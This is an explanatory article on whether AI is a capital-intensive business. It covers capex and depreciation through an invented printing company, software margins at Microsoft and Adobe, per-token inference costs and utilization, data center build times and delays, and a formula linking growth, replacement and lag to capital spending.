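# Is AI a capital-intensive business? Spending, revenue and the comparison with software

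## What capital intensity means and why software was thought to escape it

Capital intensity is how much a company spends on long-lasting assets relative to its revenue. Steelmakers, railways and electricity companies are capital-intensive because they have to build a great deal before they can sell anything. Software companies have traditionally had low capital intensity, and some became very large while buying little equipment.

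AI companies sell something that looks like software, but running it takes data centers (large buildings full of computers) and accelerators, the chips that do AI calculations. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent) own most of these data centers. Their spending has grown so fast that investors and economists disagree about whether AI is a new kind of software or something closer to manufacturing. In particular, they disagree about whether revenue can outgrow the spending, and whether the spending is high because the industry is young or because the business will always need it.

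### The accounting terms

Larkfield, an invented company, prints and sells 50,000 photo books a year at $20 each, so its revenue is $1 million. At the start of its first year, it buys a printing press for $500,000. The purchase is capital expenditure, or capex, because the press will work for more than a year. Larkfield also spends $400,000 on office salaries, rent and advertising, which accountants call operating expenses because they are used up within the year.

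Larkfield expects the press to last five years, so it charges a fifth of the price, $100,000, to each year's accounts instead of charging the full price to the first year. That yearly charge is called depreciation. Paper, ink, electricity and postage cost $6 a book, or $300,000. Subtracting depreciation and these other direct costs from revenue leaves $600,000, a gross margin of 60%. After operating expenses, Larkfield has a profit of $200,000.

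Larkfield's bank balance still falls in the first year, even though the company makes a profit. Depreciation is an accounting entry, not a payment, so operations bring in $300,000 of cash (ignoring tax and interest), while the press costs $500,000. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, is therefore minus $200,000. Capital intensity, which is capital expenditure divided by revenue, is 50%. In the second year Larkfield has no press to buy, so on the same sales its free cash flow is $300,000 and its capital intensity is zero. Over the five-year life of the press, capital intensity averages 10%.

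Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For Larkfield it is $6, as long as the press has spare capacity. But if the press can print only 60,000 books a year, the next book requires a second press and so costs far more than $6 to produce.

### The software baseline

Suppose Larkfield gives up printing and sells the program its customers used for laying out their books, again for $20. Writing the program costs $400,000 in programmers' wages. Each download costs perhaps 50 cents in card fees and bandwidth. Doubling sales from 50,000 copies to 100,000 would bring in another $1 million and cost another $25,000. Doubling sales of printed books would also have brought in another $1 million, but it would have required a second press and another $300,000 of paper, ink, electricity and postage.

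Real software companies came fairly close to this. Microsoft's *Income Statements* (2000) and the cash flow figures in the same annual report cover the year to June 2000, when the company sold packaged programs and licenses. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, got 88% of its revenue from subscriptions in the year to November 2018.

| | Microsoft, fiscal 2000 | Adobe, fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $22.96 billion | $9.03 billion |
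| Revenue growth | 16% | 24% |
| Gross margin | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Capital intensity | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Research and development as a share of revenue | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | 57% | 42% |

(Microsoft's free cash flow is flattering. About $5.5 billion of it came from tax benefits on employees' stock options, and without them the share would be 33%.)

Microsoft's revenue also grew faster than its capital spending. Between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2000, revenue rose by 50% and yearly capital expenditure by 34%, so capital intensity fell from 4.3% to 3.8%. Copying software also got cheaper. Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2000) reports that the cost of revenue fell from 16.1% of revenue in 1998 to 14.3% in 1999, and attributes the drop mainly to a shift from boxed products to licenses for PC makers and large organizations. The use of CD-ROMs,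 which cost less than floppy disks, also helped.

Low capital intensity did not mean low investment. Microsoft recorded research and development as an expense in the year it spent the money, so its code hardly appeared as capital expenditure, even though it could go on selling for years. If research and development is counted as investment, both companies invested about 20% of their revenue. Software differed because most of its investment went on wages, and the cost of writing a program did not depend on how many copies the company later sold.

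Marginal cost was also never quite zero, especially once programs moved online. Adobe's cost of providing subscriptions rose by 30% in fiscal 2018, about as fast as its subscription revenue, which rose by 29%. That cost remained small, at about ten cents per dollar of subscription revenue, and part of it was for royalties and advertising space rather than computing. Adobe also paid other companies for hosting and data center space, so some of the equipment behind its products appeared in those companies' accounts instead of its own. Google and Amazon were building large data centers well before the AI boom, so the low figures above describe software companies better than they describe the internet industry as a whole.

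### Where the comparison with manufacturing came from

Casado and Bornstein (2020), two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early case that AI would not share these economics. *The New Business of AI (and How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*, published that February, put the gross margins of AI companies at 50–60% in many cases, against 60–80% or more for comparable subscription software. It found that AI companies often spent a quarter or more of their revenue on rented computing, and that many spent up to 10–15% on people who prepared and labeled training data. Companies also had to keep retraining their models because the data the models handled kept changing. The underlying difficulty was that when a model is in operation, "every input needs to be handled, one way or the other." Casado and Bornstein expected these costs to fall, but not to the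 near-zero level of software.

The evidence on AI companies' margins was thin, since it came from interviews with several founders. Many of the companies were startups that adapted their models to each new customer, so the numbers are no guide to the margins of OpenAI or Anthropic today. More important here, Casado and Bornstein were comparing AI with services firms, whose gross margins they put at 30–50%, and not with factories. The startups they described relied on cloud providers for their computing, and a company that rents its computing can have a mediocre gross margin and low capital intensity at the same time.

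The idea of "AI factories" came from Nvidia, the leading seller of accelerators, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced it in a keynote on March 22, 2022 (Data Center Frontier, *NVIDIA*, 2022). According to Caulfield's *Keynote Wrap-Up*, on Nvidia's own blog, Huang described data centers that take in raw data, refine it and put out intelligence around the clock. By May 2025 he was instead saying that the factories take in energy and produce tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that customers are billed for (quoted in Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth 'Trillions of Dollars'*, 2025).

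The change of product matters because the factory has to make new tokens for each customer. The 2022 factory mainly trained models, and a trained model resembles a program in that the company makes it once and uses it many times. NVIDIA's web page *AI Factories* accordingly uses measures like those for a manufacturing plant, such as output per second, cost per token, utilization and uptime. *5 Key Takeaways from Jensen Huang's GTC Keynote* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Huang was still using the factory image in March 2026.

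Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the machines, summarized the economics in 2025 as "The more you buy, the more you make." Air Street Press' *From AI datacenter to AI factory* (May 2025) dismissed the term "AI factory" as a political rebranding that helps companies win subsidies and energy permits. It objected that traditional factories make physical goods and that nobody calls a power plant a "power factory". This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't change the economics. The same article calls AI infrastructure capital-intensive, and power plants are very capital-intensive too.

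Investors took up the theme in 2025. In July Willison (2025) quoted an essay by the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky, who estimated that spending on AI data centers, as a share of the economy, was around 20% of railroad spending at its peak. Kedrosky stressed that, unlike railroads, data centers are short-lived and need new hardware often to keep their margins. In an August column for the Wall Street Journal, *The AI Boom's Hidden Risk to the Economy*, Greg Ip observed that investors were valuing the big technology companies as if their new "asset-heavy" business would earn as much as their old "asset-light" one. Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle, told Ip that there was no evidence of this yet, and that the spending might prove hugely productive but too late for current shareholders.

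Advisor Perspectives' *Big Tech’s ‘Spend Little, Earn Lots’ Formula Is Threatened By AI* (2025), a Bloomberg story of December 2, reported that Microsoft's capital expenditure had reached 25% of its revenue, more than three times the level ten years earlier and over six times the level in fiscal 2000. That put it well above companies in oil exploration and telecommunications. In the same story, the fund manager Jim Morrow called big technology the most capital-intensive sector in the market. The story's company figures support a weaker claim, that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon ranked in the top fifth of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by capital intensity.

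By August 2026, concern had shifted from capital intensity to cash. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America's biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It's risky for everyone* (2026) reported projections that five leading AI companies would have negative free cash flow in 2027. Negative free cash flow means that a company is investing more than its operations bring in, but it doesn't show whether the investment will pay off. Larkfield had negative free cash flow in its first year even though its business was good.

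### Three claims in one

The statement that AI is a manufacturing business combines at least three claims. Any of them could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

**Each unit of output has a real cost.** A law firm meets this description with hardly any equipment, since every hour of advice takes an hour of somebody's time. Whether AI meets it is still disputed. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a trained model as something that a company can often offer to millions of users "at minimal additional cost", without the capacity limits of ordinary machines. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) argues instead that computing capacity is scarce and loses value quickly, so its owners have to keep it busy, as a manufacturer does with costly machinery. The two views can be partly reconciled, because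 the cost of extra output depends on spare capacity. Larkfield's extra book cost little while the press had spare time but was ruinously expensive once the press was full. For AI, the cost depends on how much computing one more answer takes and how soon a growing number of answers fills the machines.

**The company must buy capital before revenue arrives.** A toll bridge is the simplest example. Each additional car costs almost nothing, but the owner has to finish the whole bridge before the first car pays. Thomas's remark about shareholders is an example of this claim. The claim is about timing, so returns may still be excellent later. A fast-growing company will look worse than it is, because this year's revenue comes from last year's assets while this year's spending pays for next year's. Testing the claim requires following a group of assets over several years to see what they earn.

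**The company must replace its capital often.** Kedrosky made this point about hardware, and Casado and Bornstein had earlier made a similar one about models, describing retraining as a continuing cost. The relevant measure is replacement spending, the part of capital expenditure that only replaces what has worn out or become obsolete. A company can postpone expansion in a bad year, but it can't put off replacement for long without losing output or falling behind its competitors.

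The third claim matters most for whether high spending will last. Suppose Larkfield returns to printing and grows until it has five presses and $5 million of revenue. While it is expanding, it buys three presses a year, one as a replacement and two for growth. This costs $1.5 million, so its capital intensity is 30%. When sales level off, it buys only the replacement, for $500,000 a year, and capital intensity drops to 10%. Now suppose that the presses last two years instead of five. Larkfield then has to replace two and a half presses a year on average, for $1.25 million, and its capital intensity is 25% even without growth.

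Capital intensity is structural when it stays high after growth slows. By that standard, the company with two-year presses has a structural problem, while the company with five-year presses spent mostly to grow. The difference is one of degree, though. Even 10% of revenue is about three times the share that Microsoft spent in fiscal 2000 or Adobe in fiscal 2018.

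## What it costs to produce one more answer

Suppose an employee at Larkfield asks a chatbot to shorten a letter. The request goes to a data center, where a group of accelerators already holds the model in memory. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that researchers often use to measure costs, has 671 billion of them. Even compressed, they take up about 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip, so several chips have to share the work.

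### From prompt to answer

The chips first process the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which keeps their calculating units busy. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In this stage, called decoding, the chips fetch weights from memory again for every new token and do very little arithmetic with each weight. Decoding speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, and most of the calculating units sit idle.

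*InferenceX Articles* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, gives the example of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips running GLM-5, another downloadable model. The server can read 64 trillion bytes a second from memory, and the model requires about 21 billion bytes per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a maximum of about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. Real servers are much slower because the chips also lose time starting and coordinating each step.

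Serving one user at a time would be very wasteful, because once the chips have read the weights from memory, they can use them to produce the next token for many users at once. The Larkfield letter is therefore processed together with other users' requests. This is called batching, and it makes each token cheaper but slows the response for every user. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which made each token about thirty times as expensive.

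Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that an H100 chip needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its calculating units busy with a conventional model. With DeepSeek-R1 it needs about 4,700, because that model has 256 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. Users' tokens are spread among the experts, so each read from memory serves fewer tokens. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 costs $21 per million output tokens on a single eight-chip server with sixteen users, and $0.26 on a busy 96-chip cluster.

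That gap is probably overstated. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip aimed at small operators, and their single server is old and lightly loaded. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the same model at $0.08 per million tokens on newer B300 chips with about 180 simultaneous users. (SemiAnalysis labels these figures inconsistently, as a cost per output token in one place and per token of any kind in another, but they are far below $21 on either reading.) Large operators still have an advantage because they have enough customers to fill big batches at a good speed.

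While the chips generate an answer, they store intermediate results for every token in the conversation. If the next request starts with the same text, they can reuse those results and skip most of the prefill. This caching matters most for coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the growing history with each one. In SemiAnalysis' replay of real coding sessions, the median request contained 140,000 tokens of input, and a perfect cache could have supplied 99.2% of it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of such sessions at about one cent per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 at moderate speed. That average is low because most of the tokens come from the cache. The cost of a whole session also depends on how many tokens it uses, which can be a great many.

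The stored results also take up memory, so a few long conversations can crowd out many short ones. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, examines an hour of peak traffic on a system that sorted requests by prompt length. Batches of short prompts were on average 14 times as large as batches of long ones. Long prompts made up less than 9% of requests but occupied over 60% of the chips, which made each one about 26 times as expensive as a short one. On these numbers, 10% more traffic could require under 3% more chips or over 70% more, depending on whether the added prompts are short or long. Forecasts that multiply the number of users by an average cost per answer can therefore be badly inaccurate.

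Reasoning models raise the cost again because they write out long chains of working before they answer, and every token of that working has to be decoded. Cost per token can hide this increase. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a request into a fixed part and a part that grows with each output token. If the fixed part is 100 units and each output token adds 1 unit, an answer of 100 tokens uses 200 units, or 2 per token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens uses 1,100 units, or 1.1 per token. The longer answer uses five and a half times as much energy in total, although it uses only slightly more than half as much per token.

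### Cost per token

For a given model, chip and type of request, the calculation is simple:

**cost per token = hourly cost of the accelerator ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilization)**

Utilization here means a chip's actual output as a share of its maximum output, not the share of time it is active. A chip serving a single user can appear busy all day on a standard monitoring tool while producing a few percent of what it could.

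Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect on a rented H100 that cost $6.98 an hour. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from Meta, and each request had 512 tokens of prompt and 256 of answer. At full load the chip produced 6,238 tokens a second, or about 22.5 million an hour, which works out at $0.31 per million. At 30% utilization the same formula gives $1.04. Patil varied the number of requests and got these results:

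| Requests per second | Utilization | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

Few customers would accept the wait that comes with the cheapest tokens. If the operator promises that 99% of requests will start within 0.3 seconds, this chip can handle only about 25 requests a second, and the lowest practical cost is $0.37. Patil used random text and switched caching off, so a well-run service could achieve a lower cost. The tests also did not measure how much of their capacity commercial data centers use.

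The hourly cost of a chip also varies widely, though less than utilization. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and run. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renters were paying specialist AI clouds $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Patil paid the list price at Microsoft's cloud. At full load, Patil's model would cost about 5 cents per million tokens at the large cloud company's own cost, 12 cents at the October rental price and 31 cents at Microsoft's list price, ignoring small differences between versions of the chip.

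Estimates for newer chips are closer together, at least for owners. SemiAnalysis puts the B300 at $2.26 an hour. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) uses a total of $1.013 million for an eight-chip B300 system over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.85 per chip-hour. Owners incur these costs every hour, whether or not anyone sends a request.

### Idle chips and full chips

The short-run marginal cost of an answer is the extra money the company spends to produce it with chips it already has. The long-run marginal cost also includes the new chips that a lasting increase in traffic would require, which makes it much higher for AI.

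Yuan and Long's eight-chip server costs $350,000. Spread over two years of continuous running, that is $20 an hour, and electricity adds another $1. Their 96-chip cluster consists of twelve such servers and generates 963 million tokens an hour. When the cluster is full, another million tokens costs its owner 26 cents in hardware and electricity. When it has spare capacity, the owner pays only for the electricity, which is about 1.2 cents per million tokens.

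The ratio of hardware to electricity costs depends on the assumptions. If the servers last five years instead of two, hardware costs $8 an hour and electricity is a ninth of the total instead of about a twentieth. A busy cluster may also draw more power than Yuan and Long allow for, and their figures leave out the building, the staff and the processing of prompts. Even after accounting for all of this, hardware would still cost more than electricity.

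The cost of one more answer depends on how busy the chips are, so AI can look like either software or a factory. At four in the morning, with half the chips idle, an extra answer costs little more than a download. At the busiest hour, it makes other people wait or requires another chip. A company that has to build for the busiest hour will have spare capacity most of the day, but will still need more chips when peak traffic grows.

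Even an idle chip has some cost if it could be put to another use. A large cloud company can use the same accelerators to develop models or answer requests, or rent them out by the hour. If someone would pay $2.74 an hour for an H100, keeping it on standby costs the owner that rent.

Demand for rented AI chips was strong in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s for immediate rental as sold out from February to April, while the usual range for contracts rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Kress had an obvious interest in saying so, but the rental data also show rising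 prices.

Rental prices for newer chips are harder to establish. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28 but did not name the index it used. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $5.45 for a broader group of recent chips that includes some much cheaper models. Both prices are at least twice the $2.26 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own a B300. When rent is that far above the cost of ownership, spare capacity is scarce and the long-run figure is the better guide.

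Even at the long-run cost of 26 cents per million tokens, a short answer of 1,000 tokens costs about a fortieth of a cent to generate. But the cost of an AI product keeps growing with use, unlike that of software. Larkfield's layout program costs 50 cents to deliver, and a customer can then use it every day for years at no further cost to Larkfield. A single AI customer who runs agents all day can use as many tokens as thousands of people who ask an occasional question.

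### How far the factory comparison holds

Much of the comparison with a factory works. The machines limit output, most of the cost is fixed, and each unit costs more when the plant is half empty. AI also has something like yield, the share of a factory's output that is good enough to sell, because an answer that arrives too late or an agent that fails halfway still uses machine time. ICONIQ, an investment firm, surveyed over 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) mentions a workflow that should have cost ten cents a run but cost more than $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves. Almost half the companies said their agents still needed human help on at least 30% of tasks.

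Every book that Larkfield prints uses up paper, but an AI data center has no equivalent raw material. The closest is electricity, which is about 5% of the hourly cost in Yuan and Long's example. A fall in sales therefore saves an AI company much less than it would save a printer.

The same chips can also produce almost any kind of answer, drafting a contract one second and debugging a program the next, with no retooling. SemiAnalysis says operators can switch ordinary accelerators between processing prompts (prefill), producing cheap, slow answers and producing expensive, fast ones as demand changes through the day. Chips designed only for very fast answers can't be reassigned this way, so an operator who buys too many may leave some idle.

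An AI developer can also deploy a better model almost immediately by copying it onto all its suitable chips, whereas a carmaker with a better design has to equip each factory to build it. Making the copy costs almost nothing, but each working copy of a model like DeepSeek-R1 takes up hundreds of gigabytes of expensive memory.

A power station or an airline may be a closer match than a factory. Larkfield can print books in a quiet month and sell them at Christmas, but nobody can stockpile answers to questions that customers haven't asked yet. Caching helps a little by saving work on repeated text. Otherwise, an unused hour of computing time is lost, like an empty seat on a plane, so operators have a reason to offer discounts for work that can wait. Patil notes that developers charge about half price for bulk requests that don't need an immediate answer.

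### Companies that build on other firms' models

Many companies that sell AI products own no accelerators. They send their customers' requests to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay by the token. They pay the same list price at any hour, however busy the developer's chips are. Like law firms, these companies have low capital intensity and a substantial marginal cost.

Their gross margins reflect this. ICONIQ found an average of 45% on AI products in 2025, and the companies expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Both projections fall within the range Casado and Bornstein gave in 2020, well below the roughly 87% that Microsoft and Adobe earned from software. SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*, which covers ICONIQ's previous edition, reports an average of 41% for 2024. It also reports that as a product grows, the cost of running models rises from 20% to 23% of total spending, while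 the cost of staff falls from 32% to 26%. In a traditional software company, growth mostly spreads the cost of staff over more customers. Growth does the same for a company selling AI products, but it also increases the company's spending on tokens.

These numbers deserve some caution because the executives reported their own margins and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) attributes the improvement to cheaper inference, larger scale, and routing easy requests to cheaper models, not to an ability to charge more. The companies that run the models may have quite different margins. Tunguz, an investor, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10–15 million.

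A flat monthly fee is risky when each use costs the seller money. Suppose Larkfield adds an AI assistant to its layout program for $20 a month and signs up 100 customers. Ninety-five of them use $4 of tokens each, and five use $100 each. Revenue is $2,000, tokens cost $880, and Larkfield keeps $1,120. If five of the light users become heavy users, revenue stays the same but the token bill rises to $1,360, and Larkfield keeps only $640.

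If the $20 covers the first $10 of tokens and customers pay for the rest at cost, Larkfield keeps $1,570 a month with five heavy users and $1,540 with ten. Heavy use then barely affects how much Larkfield keeps, unless the extra charge drives those customers away.

In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies that charged by consumption rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and the share that charged by results, such as a solved support request, rose from 18% to 23%. Subscriptions remained the most common model, at 57%, and many companies now combine a subscription with usage charges. SaaStr reports that 84% of the companies that charge by consumption pass at least part of the token bill on to their customers.

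## Why capital spending runs ahead of revenue during growth

A growing company looks more capital-intensive than it will once growth slows, because this year's spending helps produce next year's revenue. The effect is larger when revenue takes longer to arrive and when it is growing faster.

### From land to the first bill

The first step is to find a site with enough electricity. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the average wait for grid power in the United States at four years, up from 12–18 months in 2022. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports waits of seven to ten years in several cities. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power on site.

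These waits cost less than their length suggests, because a place in the queue is cheap and the large payments don't begin until construction. Texas, for example, charges a minimum of $100,000 to study a request, which is tiny compared with the price of a building full of accelerators.

*Electrical Contractor* reports that a data center building usually takes 18–24 months to construct. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the largest AI sites using satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that those sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI by default allows another 150 days after the roof is on to fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network.

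Builders have been getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects due in 2025, found that the median build took five months less than its older benchmarks. This speedup applies only to projects that break ground, and many never do. Nearly 600 projects had a stated opening year of 2026, but SynMax expected only about 200 of them to open that year.

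Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before it can put servers inside, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors (call transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). He said the company buys the servers and their chips last, only a few months before switching them on, and they bring in significant revenue right away. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, excerpted by Amazon, Jassy put the gap between paying and billing at 6–24 months, depending on the component.

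The average gap between spending and revenue is closer to the few months for servers than to the two years for buildings, because servers cost more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, and 35% on data centers. Suppose a company pays for servers four months ahead and spreads its building costs evenly over the two years before the servers go in. The average dollar is then spent about seven months before it starts to bring in revenue. If the company paid all the building costs two full years ahead, the average would be 11 months. This estimate is rough because it combines Alphabet's spending with Amazon's timing and assumes no delays.

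### Delays

Data centers often open late. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, expected the first 50 megawatts of its New Jersey site within four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, because suppliers delivered equipment late and installing the power and cooling systems took far longer than putting up the shell. They add that this is still very fast for the industry. Wang (2025), in *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B*, reports that rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days in Denton, Texas. That delayed a 260-megawatt site for CoreWeave, another specialist AI cloud, by several months.

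Permits can delay a data center by years. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that has neither a federal permit nor permission to cross state land. In September, Oracle warned its partners that power might arrive late but kept its opening date, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

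It is harder to say how common such delays are. The same article cites a Financial Times count of at least 47 large American projects that developers delayed or withdrew in 2026, or that failed to win approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that most cancellations involve projects that had little more than a press release. Their own forecast of what the large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. They sell that forecast, and some of the delays below came later, but SynMax's count also suggests that many announced projects were never going to open on time. The same caution applies to estimates like the one reported by Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections. SynMax expected about 10 gigawatts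 to open in all of 2026.

A delay can make capital intensity look better or worse, depending on whether the company has already paid for the chips. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft also lowered its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because some computing capacity from outside suppliers had slipped into the first half of 2027 (金融界, 2026, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*). The lower spending therefore reflected capacity that Microsoft wanted but could not get.

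Suppliers lose revenue when data centers are finished late. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because a developer was behind schedule. IREN, which also rents out accelerators, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The worst case is when the chips arrive before the building is ready, because the company has already paid for them and they earn nothing while newer chips come onto the market.

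### Construction in progress

If Larkfield pays for a press in October and the installers finish in March, it lists the press in its year-end accounts as construction in progress, which some companies call "assets not yet in service". This category covers things a company has bought or partly built but can't use yet. They bring in no revenue, and the company doesn't depreciate them until they go into service.

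At Alphabet (2026), assets not yet in service rose from $78.6 billion in December 2025 to $122.8 billion in June 2026, when they made up 38% of the net value of its property and equipment. This rise accounted for more than half of the increase in that net value over the six months. Meta's construction in progress almost doubled during 2025, from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion.

Any company that is expanding quickly will have a large balance, so the balance doesn't prove that projects are late, but it does give a second way to estimate the lag. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Alphabet spent about $81 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, $122.8 billion is about nine months of spending, which is within the range of seven to 11 months calculated above. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Alphabet's spending was rising and the company had not yet paid for everything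 it had received.

While a data center is under construction, the company postpones depreciation and can also add the interest on money borrowed for construction to the cost of the asset instead of deducting it from profit. Alphabet treated $628 million of interest this way in the first half of 2026, compared with $171 million a year earlier. These costs start to reduce profit when the data centers open. Amazon's finance chief said in late 2025 that depreciation on new data centers was already reducing margins, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025).

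Companies report unfinished projects in different ways. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026* (2025) gives CoreWeave's capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2025 as $1.9 billion, but the company's construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion in the same quarter. The capital expenditure figure can't have included everything CoreWeave was putting into unfinished sites, so dividing it by revenue would make the company look less capital-intensive than it was.

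### The capital-intensity formula

When Larkfield had five presses, its capital intensity was 30%, a figure we can also calculate from its growth and replacement rates. Each $500,000 press supported $1 million of yearly sales, so capital per dollar of revenue, or k, was 0.5. Each year the company bought presses equal to 60% of those it had, 40% for growth and 20% for replacement, and 60% times 0.5 is 30%.

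Now suppose the manufacturer wants payment a year in advance. Larkfield has to pay this year for the presses it will need next year, when it will have seven. Sixty percent of seven is 4.2 presses, which cost $2.1 million. Revenue this year is still $5 million, so capital intensity rises to 42%, although the presses cost the same and print just as many books.

For a company that grows steadily, the general version is:

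**capital intensity = (g + d) × k × e^(gT)**

- g is the growth rate of revenue. If k stays the same, the assets have to grow at this rate too.
- d is depreciation, here the share of the assets that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- k is capital per dollar of revenue. It turns a percentage of the assets into a percentage of revenue.
- T is the average lag, in years, between paying for an asset and earning revenue from it.
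- e^(gT) is how many times larger revenue will be by the time the new assets start work. The number e, about 2.718, comes in because the formula compounds growth continuously.

Because g is compounded continuously, it is a little lower than the growth rate that companies report. A g of 0.40 means that revenue rises by 49% over a full year, about as fast as Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew in the September quarter of 2026.

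The sum g + d separates the two kinds of spending. The part with g pays for growth, and the part with d is replacement spending. Here is a company with k = 1, d = 0.20 and T = 1:

| g | Revenue growth over a year | Growth spending, share of revenue | Replacement spending, share of revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 49% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 22% | 24% | 24% | 49% |
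| 0.10 | 11% | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The technology is the same in every row. A company's capital spending could fall from 90% to 20% of revenue just because it stopped growing, without better chips or a cheaper way to run models. Replacement spending is 30% of revenue in the top row, rather than 20%, because the company is paying for next year's replacements and will have about 50% more assets by then.

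But the ratio stops falling at 20%, which is still more than five times what Microsoft spent in fiscal 2000.

The value k = 1 is a round number, and the true value may well be higher. Jassy said that Amazon's servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in a little less than three years. If half of revenue is left after running costs, a dollar of equipment has to bring in about 67 cents of revenue a year to pay for itself in that time, which makes k about 1.5 before counting the building. Every capital intensity percentage in the table would then be 1.5 times as large, ranging from 134% at the top to 30% at the bottom.

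The lag matters only while a company is growing. Reducing T to six months would lower the top row from 90% to 73% and leave the bottom row unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, waits will probably lengthen by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing capacity, as companies need new power plants and eventually new chip factories. If T rose to two years, the top row would be 134%. The faster construction that SynMax measured suggests shorter waits, but it covers only one stage of the process.

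### When revenue outgrows capital spending

If growth is steady and k, d and T don't change, capital spending is a fixed share of revenue, so the two grow at the same rate. A company in the top row with $100 million of revenue has $90 million of capital spending. A year later it has $149 million of revenue and $134 million of capital spending. Its older assets are earning by then, but the next batch is 49% larger than the last.

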